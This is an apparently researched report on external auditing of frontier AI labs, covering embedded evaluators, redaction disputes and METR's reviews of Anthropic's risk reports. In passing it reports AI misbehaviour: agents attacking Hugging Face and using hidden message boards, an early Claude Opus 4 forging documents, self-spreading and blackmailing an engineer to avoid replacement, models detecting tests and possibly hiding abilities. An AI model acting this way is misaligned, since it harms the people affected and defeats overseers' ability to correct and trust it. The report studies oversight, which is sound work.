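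The four AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues grade a whole audit, not only the access behind it.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reach conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the suggested baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
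| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust and cover more of the company's systems and decision-making | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Deep access does not guarantee high assurance. A team with the full weights of one model for a week would have excellent access to that model, but could say little about the company's security or about models the team never saw. AAL-4 is especially demanding because the auditors would need to know that nobody had withheld a relevant record. An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think some could become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software.

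### From 2024 to the summer of 2026

In 2024 critics often complained that labs hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Critics could find only one recent case of a lab sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator. They had missed that Google had given several outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and let them turn off its safety filters. Someone at one lab defended labs' general reluctance by saying that outside evaluators were slow and that in-house staff were far better at drawing out a model's abilities.

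By 2025 pre-release tests were more common, but often short. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is enough time to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to write new ones or work out why a result looks odd.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* went further. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The exercise covered risks from AI agents the companies used internally, so it did not depend on a model launch. However, METR had little time for each company because it covered all four in a month.

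In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then let outsiders investigate on its premises. Two METR staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent a total of six days there studying how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nearly all their data came from a single week, although the agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that week. The investigators could explain much about the agents, but Redwood Research noted that the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned fixes.

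### Why testing the finished model may be too late

Two months after the attack, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo gave three reasons why such tests are insufficient. The first is that companies use models internally, often long before releasing them. A misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training.

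Apollo's second reason is that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who receives only the model cannot tell whether the company's monitors would notice an agent misbehaving or whether anyone would respond. The third reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. Access to earlier checkpoints might help, since an evaluator could look for signs of deception in versions of the model that had not yet learned to hide them.

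Apollo stands to gain work from embedded evaluation, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat. But METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and the message boards at OpenAI support that. An embedded evaluator might still not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had all the access Apollo wants and did not prevent it. An outsider would have helped only by noticing something the staff had missed or by getting managers to take it more seriously.

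### The embedded arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators "employee-like" access so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access at OpenAI. Both companies also made a looser promise to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

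On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. There is about one METR evaluator for every 900 Anthropic employees, so the team will have to choose a few questions to investigate. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require some redactions.

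A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI gives each evaluator access to the material needed for a specific assignment.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's models and the risks they pose | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Only six people for the whole company |
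| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | A fixed set of claims over four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers one run |
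| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on any further access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's project is the broadest of the four at OpenAI. Its team of six will examine training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). For example, the team will check whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developer and whether they have tried to while OpenAI's staff were using them.

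Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can take the dispute to the OpenAI board's safety committee, and it will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. That record could be useful because evaluators seldom report what they wanted to see but could not.

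Transluce also said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and the projects but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work.

The difference between assigned and employee-like access matters most for problems that nobody has thought to ask about. An evaluator who can browse internal tools may come across a worrying message while looking for something else, while one who sees only material OpenAI has selected can judge it well and still not know what else exists. A narrow assignment is sensible for a six-week project, because a team with access to the whole company might spend the six weeks learning where things are.

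Embedded evaluators need more than access to be useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### What access costs the companies

A company that gives outside evaluators more access risks leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities. An evaluator who studies the safety filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This risk already exists, since METR now has embedded arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

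Companies can reduce these risks by logging what each person opens, showing the most sensitive documents to a few people on site, or letting evaluators run analyses through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This would protect secrets, but the evaluator would have to trust the summary.

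Outside tests take up staff time as well. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support. According to someone familiar with the work, the difficulty was keeping the model running while engineers rebuilt the systems around it, and the contacts on both sides kept changing. The same person thought sharing a model was easy once a company had set up the access. If so, outside tests should take less staff time with practice, at least when they are simple. Embedded evaluators will probably always take more, because researchers have to explain things to them.

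### What evaluators have to protect

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from the developer, since a test loses its value if the developer can train a model on it. Keeping questions secret is harder for an embedded evaluator who works on the company's own machines.

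Outside evaluators also have to protect what companies show them. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers testing a model can see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns in its policy that even forecasting on a public prediction market could reveal confidential information.

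These precautions did not prevent two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) described in August. In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app the researcher had built with AI switched off the login check. An attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that gives a program access to a company's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

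METR was slow to notice partly because it normally uses so much computing power. The developer had also given it free credits, so METR received no bill and the key had no spending limit. Free access can therefore weaken an evaluator's security as well as its financial independence.

The second incident was potentially more serious. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally put some data from sensitive models into a database behind its public website, where a bug made the data retrievable. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tested the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken any private data.

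METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it could. It has described the incidents frankly, but they show why a company might hesitate to share its secrets. An evaluator as small as METR may hold confidential material from several of the world's most valuable companies, and could be an easier target for thieves than any of them. If METR's staff do their most sensitive work on Anthropic's equipment, less of Anthropic's confidential material has to leave the company.

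Evaluators must also contain the models they test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's description of a hacking test run by Irregular. The test was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left it connected. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the model broke into the real one.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners, and the daily work of the two is fairly similar. Both see internal records, talk to staff and follow problems over months instead of visiting once.

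Bank examiners and outside AI evaluators have very different legal positions. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison. The agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. Banks fund the agency through compulsory fees but don't choose their examiners.

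METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. It can ask for a document, but no law obliges Anthropic to hand it over. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, as Gyges objects, though doing so soon after such a public promise would be embarrassing. A less visible way for a company to limit access would be to answer questions more slowly or let an agreement expire. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts only six weeks, so OpenAI would not need to end it early, though the two organisations intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027.

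Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its conclusions. The public may therefore learn more from METR, even though it has none of the examiners' legal powers.

Legal powers also do not stop people from adopting the outlook of those they work beside. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. Beim found that the New York Fed's staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Embedded AI evaluators may be more vulnerable, because many already think about AI much as the labs' staff do. After a few months, they may see a shortcut as normal because everyone around them does. Rotating evaluators will help less if their replacements start with the same views.

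Anthropic has said it aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Evaluators would come closest to a bank examiner's position if they had a legal right to enter a lab and stay there, which no company can grant by itself.

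## What may outside evaluators publish, and why should readers believe it?

Outside evaluators of AI companies write mostly for people who will never see the evidence, whereas bank examiners report to an agency that can read the same files they did. The gap between what evaluators have seen and what they can show readers tends to grow with access, so the best-informed evaluators may be able to show the least evidence.

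Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study this material and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The public seems to have a stronger claim to see the commercially sensitive information, because publishing figures on computing power would mainly help Anthropic's competitors. Few readers would want instructions for getting past a safety filter published, since they could be used to hurt anyone.

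Confidentiality can cover a project's existence as well as its results. METR (2026) tells only the researchers directly involved which company built an unreleased model. If a company ended such a project early, the public might never learn that it existed.

### From approval to redaction

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. A company with that power can block a report or ask for changes until it is satisfied. Readers see only the final text, so they can't tell whether an earlier draft was harsher.

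Evaluators can reduce this problem by describing what they left out. After METR published its 2025 test of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a forum comment. They included details of a checklist of assurances about the model, some longer extracts from its reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. But someone who read only the report would have missed this list.

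Companies sometimes still edit an evaluator's text. For a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version for Anthropic's system card (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this arrangement but not which words had changed. Anthropic had also supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, though METR ran a few tests of its own. Because Anthropic could influence much of the evidence and the wording, readers have to rely heavily on METR's approval of the final text.

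METR handled a different kind of change more openly in May 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended the original. Otherwise, readers might have seen only the corrected report and a milder review. But neither version assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public material its argument relied on heavily.

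For the *Frontier Risk Report*, published later that month, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to get their approval, and made minor edits after they commented. The companies could no longer veto the public report, but they still controlled much of the evidence in it.

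The terms did not improve steadily after that. On 20 October METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. This is hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have had no wish to block the review, or METR may have worded it to avoid a veto.

Anthropic gave up the veto for the team it embedded that month. METR can publish the team's conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

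| Work | Date | What the company could do to the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Some early METR reports | Before 2026 | Review the text and refuse approval |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently before approving any for release |
| METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment | October 2026 | Veto it, though Anthropic did not |
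| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Require narrow redactions |
| METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic | November 2026 | Redact any non-public information, though METR could tell readers so |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | From November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

OpenAI's right to request delays could be reasonable when a report describes a security hole that engineers are still fixing. It is more worrying when the report covers a model about to go on sale, because customers would have to decide whether to buy it without seeing the report. Readers also can't tell from the finished text that a report was delayed. Evaluators could fix that by printing the date they completed the work beside the publication date.

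### How a silent exit biases the record

In the *Frontier Risk Report* exercise, a company could withdraw without any public notice at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. That approval came after METR had written its private report on the company, so the company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to withdraw.

Suppose five companies join an exercise of this kind, and the evaluator measures how often each company's monitoring misses an AI agent that breaks the rules. The rates are 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%, which average 10%. The company with the 30% rate reads its private report and leaves. The evaluator publishes the other four results, which average 5% and go no higher than 9%. Every published figure is correct, but readers will think monitoring fails half as often as it does.

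The evaluator could correct much of this error by reporting that five companies joined and one left. It would not need to name the company, because readers could guess that a company with good results would probably have stayed. Announcing the exit would also put pressure on the others to stay. The company with the 9% rate might do so because leaving would make people suspect something worse.

But the worst company might never have joined if it could not leave quietly. The public would then have the same four results, and the evaluator would have learned nothing about the fifth company, even privately. That is a fair reason to offer a silent exit in a pilot, though it gets weaker once companies know what the exercise involves.

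Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed in METR's pilot to the end. Readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left. The option to withdraw may have affected the report even if no company used it, because a company that disliked a paragraph could threaten to leave and take all its data with it. An evaluator facing that threat might well cut the paragraph.

### The redactions in METR's November 2026 assessment

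METR's assessment of 5 November is the clearest case of deep access combined with heavy redaction. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

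METR opened with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

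This right allowed broader redactions than the "narrow" ones Anthropic had promised its embedded evaluators three weeks earlier. The assessment had begun in August, before Anthropic made that promise in October, so Anthropic may not have broken it. But readers who had heard about the promise could easily have expected to see more.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the missing details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. This is plausible, because evidence of which parts of AI research a model now does well also suggests how to use it, and a competitor could copy whatever worked. But the same reason could apply to almost anything a company knows about its own research, and only Anthropic and METR can check whether it applies to a particular redaction.

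The missing material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR reported no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but readers who disagree can't see the evidence they have to argue against.

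METR did publish its analysis of a benchmark index, with a range of uncertainty and the results of alternative methods. The analysis included internal models that customers could not use. Mowshowitz thinks these made a real difference, since the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. If Anthropic releases the internal models, other groups can check this part of the assessment more easily by running them on the same benchmarks.

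The cause of the speed-up is harder to check. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. A benchmark trend can show that models are improving faster, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of more computing power, more staff or a good idea. Readers therefore have to trust that METR weighed the hidden evidence sensibly and that none of it pointed strongly the other way. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, but much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have read it differently.

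Redacting evidence is less harmful than blocking a conclusion, because the public still gets the warning, but it can make the warning easier to dismiss. A company that disliked a finding could allow its publication, remove the best evidence for it, and then tell reporters that the evidence looked weak. Anthropic did not do this, since it broadly agreed with METR.

An evaluator who has read secret material can also correct a false impression without publishing all of it. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on the same day. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", and did not reveal its doubts about that claim. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave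 a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

### Parliament asks for the full report

The redactions soon led to a dispute with the UK Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. He gave the company a week to supply it or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

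Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White did not address each redaction, but conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

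In a letter replying the same day, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

The second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given. A confidential copy would help other developers only if somebody leaked it. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks from Parliament, but White's letter doesn't mention them. Committee members would probably need technical advisers to judge the evidence, but even without advisers they could get some idea of whether the redactions covered only commercial secrets or also embarrassing material.

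White also told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This supports the conclusions somewhat, since the company has seen all the evidence and could have disputed them. But METR published the assessment two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors may have liked hearing that the company was improving its models faster. Anthropic's agreement would be more persuasive if the conclusions had only embarrassed the company.

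Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require the company to answer rather than just ask it to.

### Trusting the evaluator or seeing the evidence

Anthropic's approach depends on readers accepting an evaluator's judgement about material they can't see. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

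Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on such tests. Companies' claims about these risks are also too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, so an evaluator who "verifies" one tells readers little. Cotra would prefer evaluators to work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing what they find. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

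Publication would also help researchers at competing companies, who learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents because sharing details in private is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could join the debate over standards. Published evidence would make it easier to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

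The last point matters a lot to anyone who doubts that evaluators are independent. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an evaluator then declares it safe. If the evaluator would clear 90% of safe companies and 20% of unsafe ones, the reader should be about 82% confident that the company is safe. If the evaluator would clear the same share of safe companies but 60% of unsafe ones, the reader should be only 60% confident. Gyges, who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, would presumably end up nearer 60%. Without seeing the evidence, Gyges and a reader who trusts METR can discuss little except METR's character.

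People accept expert opinions without seeing the evidence behind them. Financial auditors, for example, publish a short opinion on a company's accounts and keep their working papers private. But they apply detailed standards and can lose their licences or be sued if they do the work badly. AI evaluators' opinions depend much more on individual judgement.

If evaluators followed Cotra's approach and insisted on publishing nearly everything, companies would probably show them less. The published evidence would be easier to check but might miss the most important facts. This conflict between openness and access is sharpest over AI-accelerated research, because evidence about it could help competitors build stronger models as well as safer ones. METR's November assessment, which appeared six weeks after Cotra's essay, was much less open than the essay recommended.

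The approach seems more practical for other subjects. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR did not release its prompts or code, but it described its methods in an appendix, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. Describing what agents did during one incident probably gives away less than describing how a company trains its best models.

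*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more radical plan that would remove most of the secrets. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a deal between the United States and China under which, roughly speaking, anyone could see what any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. A company could hardly do this alone without giving its work to competitors who kept theirs secret.

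### Reporting the limits

METR set out its approach to limited access and redactions on 14 October 2026. It will generally accept work under these conditions and report the limits. The redaction statement in the November assessment followed this policy.

People noticed the statement, so in that respect the policy worked quite well. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both mentioned the redactions in their headlines alongside the main finding, and Byrne's committee knew there was a fuller version to ask for. If METR had refused the work, the public would have had only Anthropic's account, including the August claim that the speed-up was below a factor of two. If METR had accepted the redactions without the right to mention them, readers would have thought they were seeing its best evidence.

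But a company can then keep its secrets and still get credit for inviting an outsider in. Someone who hears that METR found a doubling may never hear about the redactions. An evaluator that always accepts the limits also has little to bargain with. It could instead tell the company in advance that if access or disclosure falls below a certain level, it will publish only a statement that it could not support a conclusion. That would still inform the public, and the company would have something to lose by withholding too much.

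The policy also depends on the contract. METR could describe the redactions because it had secured the right to do so. An evaluator without that right might have to either publish a report that misleadingly appears complete or publish nothing.

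## Where have outside and in-house findings differed?

Readers who can't see an evaluator's evidence can still compare its conclusions with the company's own. Outside evaluators and companies have examined the same model or claim and published their findings in only a few cases, most of which involve Anthropic or OpenAI. In those cases, the outside evaluators usually accepted the company's overall conclusion but criticised the evidence for it. In-house testers found some of the most alarming problems.

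### The early version of Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at any cost and put it in situations where deceiving people would help. The model tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to release that version or even use it internally.

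Anthropic published the advice in the system card when it released Opus 4 that May. It blamed the results largely on a fault in the early version, which had obeyed almost any system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), however harmful. Anthropic said it had since mostly fixed this. Its own staff had also found the fault, so outside and in-house testers broadly agreed about the early version. But readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's tests for evidence that the fix had worked.

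Publishing the advice was fairly easy for Anthropic, because it no longer planned to sell the version Apollo had criticised. It would have been much harder to publish the same advice about the final version a few days before launch.

The best-known finding in the same system card came from Anthropic's own testers. They gave Opus 4 a role at a fictional company, where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it few other options. Anthropic published the figure even though it must have known that the result would make headlines.

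### Two developers test each other's models

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results that August. Each company relaxed some safeguards so the other could test more freely. The testers worked for a competitor of the company that built the model, so they had a commercial reason to find faults.

Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning an attack. The results for GPT-4.1 were especially useful because OpenAI had released it without a safety report. But Anthropic also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as the Claude models, and that every model it tested, including Claude, sometimes resorted to blackmail.

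OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them but also got more wrong. The two companies could agree on these figures and still disagree about which models did better, because a tester may see a refusal as either sensible caution or a failure to help.

The exercise suggests that employees can be fair to a competitor and frank about their own product in the same report. It is weaker evidence of how employees behave when their company tests alone, because each company knew the other would also publish. The models had also already been released, so neither company had to consider delaying a launch over the results.

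### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest series of comparisons. In all four reviews below, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk, but its objections became more serious.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | Did METR agree? | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Yes | The models might reason about harmful aims without writing it down |
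| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Yes | The model may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests |
| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Yes, but because of other evidence | Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low | Yes, for the models Anthropic had on 15 July | Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold |

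"Sabotage" here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report, a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, samples of test data and interviews with key employees. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or its evidence.

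METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to hide anything, because it could act on a misaligned aim almost instinctively, without stating it in its written reasoning. Anthropic's tests might then miss the aim. METR considered this unlikely in such a limited model, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

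METR also criticised some of Anthropic's weaker arguments. Anthropic had taken the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick into breaking its rules as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was very weak evidence, since a very capable model might be just as easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little from pretending to be weak, because people would then give it less to do. METR replied that such a model might hide its abilities until it had a better opportunity.

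A reader who compared only the published texts would underestimate how much METR and Anthropic had disagreed and how much METR's review had improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the published version were new, and Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier ones after METR raised them.

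The March 2026 review had a similar outcome, but METR relied more on events after the model's release. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It worried that Opus 4.6 had behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo Research had met the same problem and declined to give a formal assessment. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March does not quite endorse that decision.

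### The May 2026 review

METR's harshest review was of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report about the danger that AI might automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. For example, if sixteen employees all said that a model could not replace a junior researcher, that would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one in six of their colleagues thinking it could.

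METR's own 2025 trial also gave it reason to distrust this kind of survey. Sixteen experienced programmers told METR they thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually worked 19% slower with the tools.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the model look safer. The mistake looks careless rather than deceptive. METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. Even while people were still doing part of the work, AI could greatly speed up research and so bring dangerous models closer.

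In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. In the updated version of the review, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

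This is probably the clearest case of an outsider finding weaknesses that in-house staff had missed or accepted. Anyone trained in survey design could have spotted several of them without special access. METR's expertise and distance from the report may have helped as much as its financial independence. An internal reviewer whose job was to attack the argument might have found the same flaws.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

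The next dispute was over whether Anthropic had reached the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, described a new version of this threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold. First, the company must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI caused the difference, and not, say, more computing power.

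Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. If the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. If Anthropic had good reason to think the estimate was too high, as it said privately, and lowered it to 1.7, that chance would fall to 16%. The public wording was therefore reasonable only if the downward adjustment was sound.

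In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Whether the threshold has been crossed still matters, because a company that thinks it has not reached a threshold can put off whatever its policy requires there.

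Anthropic changed its position within days. In a securities filing the week METR published, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests METR's work may have influenced the company, but lawyers preparing a stock-market listing also had reasons to be careful about the wording. Some disagreement remains, because METR thought Anthropic's existing models might have crossed the threshold in July.

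METR had much less information when it reviewed another section of the same August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could check whether the argument made sense, but not whether the facts in it were complete.

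### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

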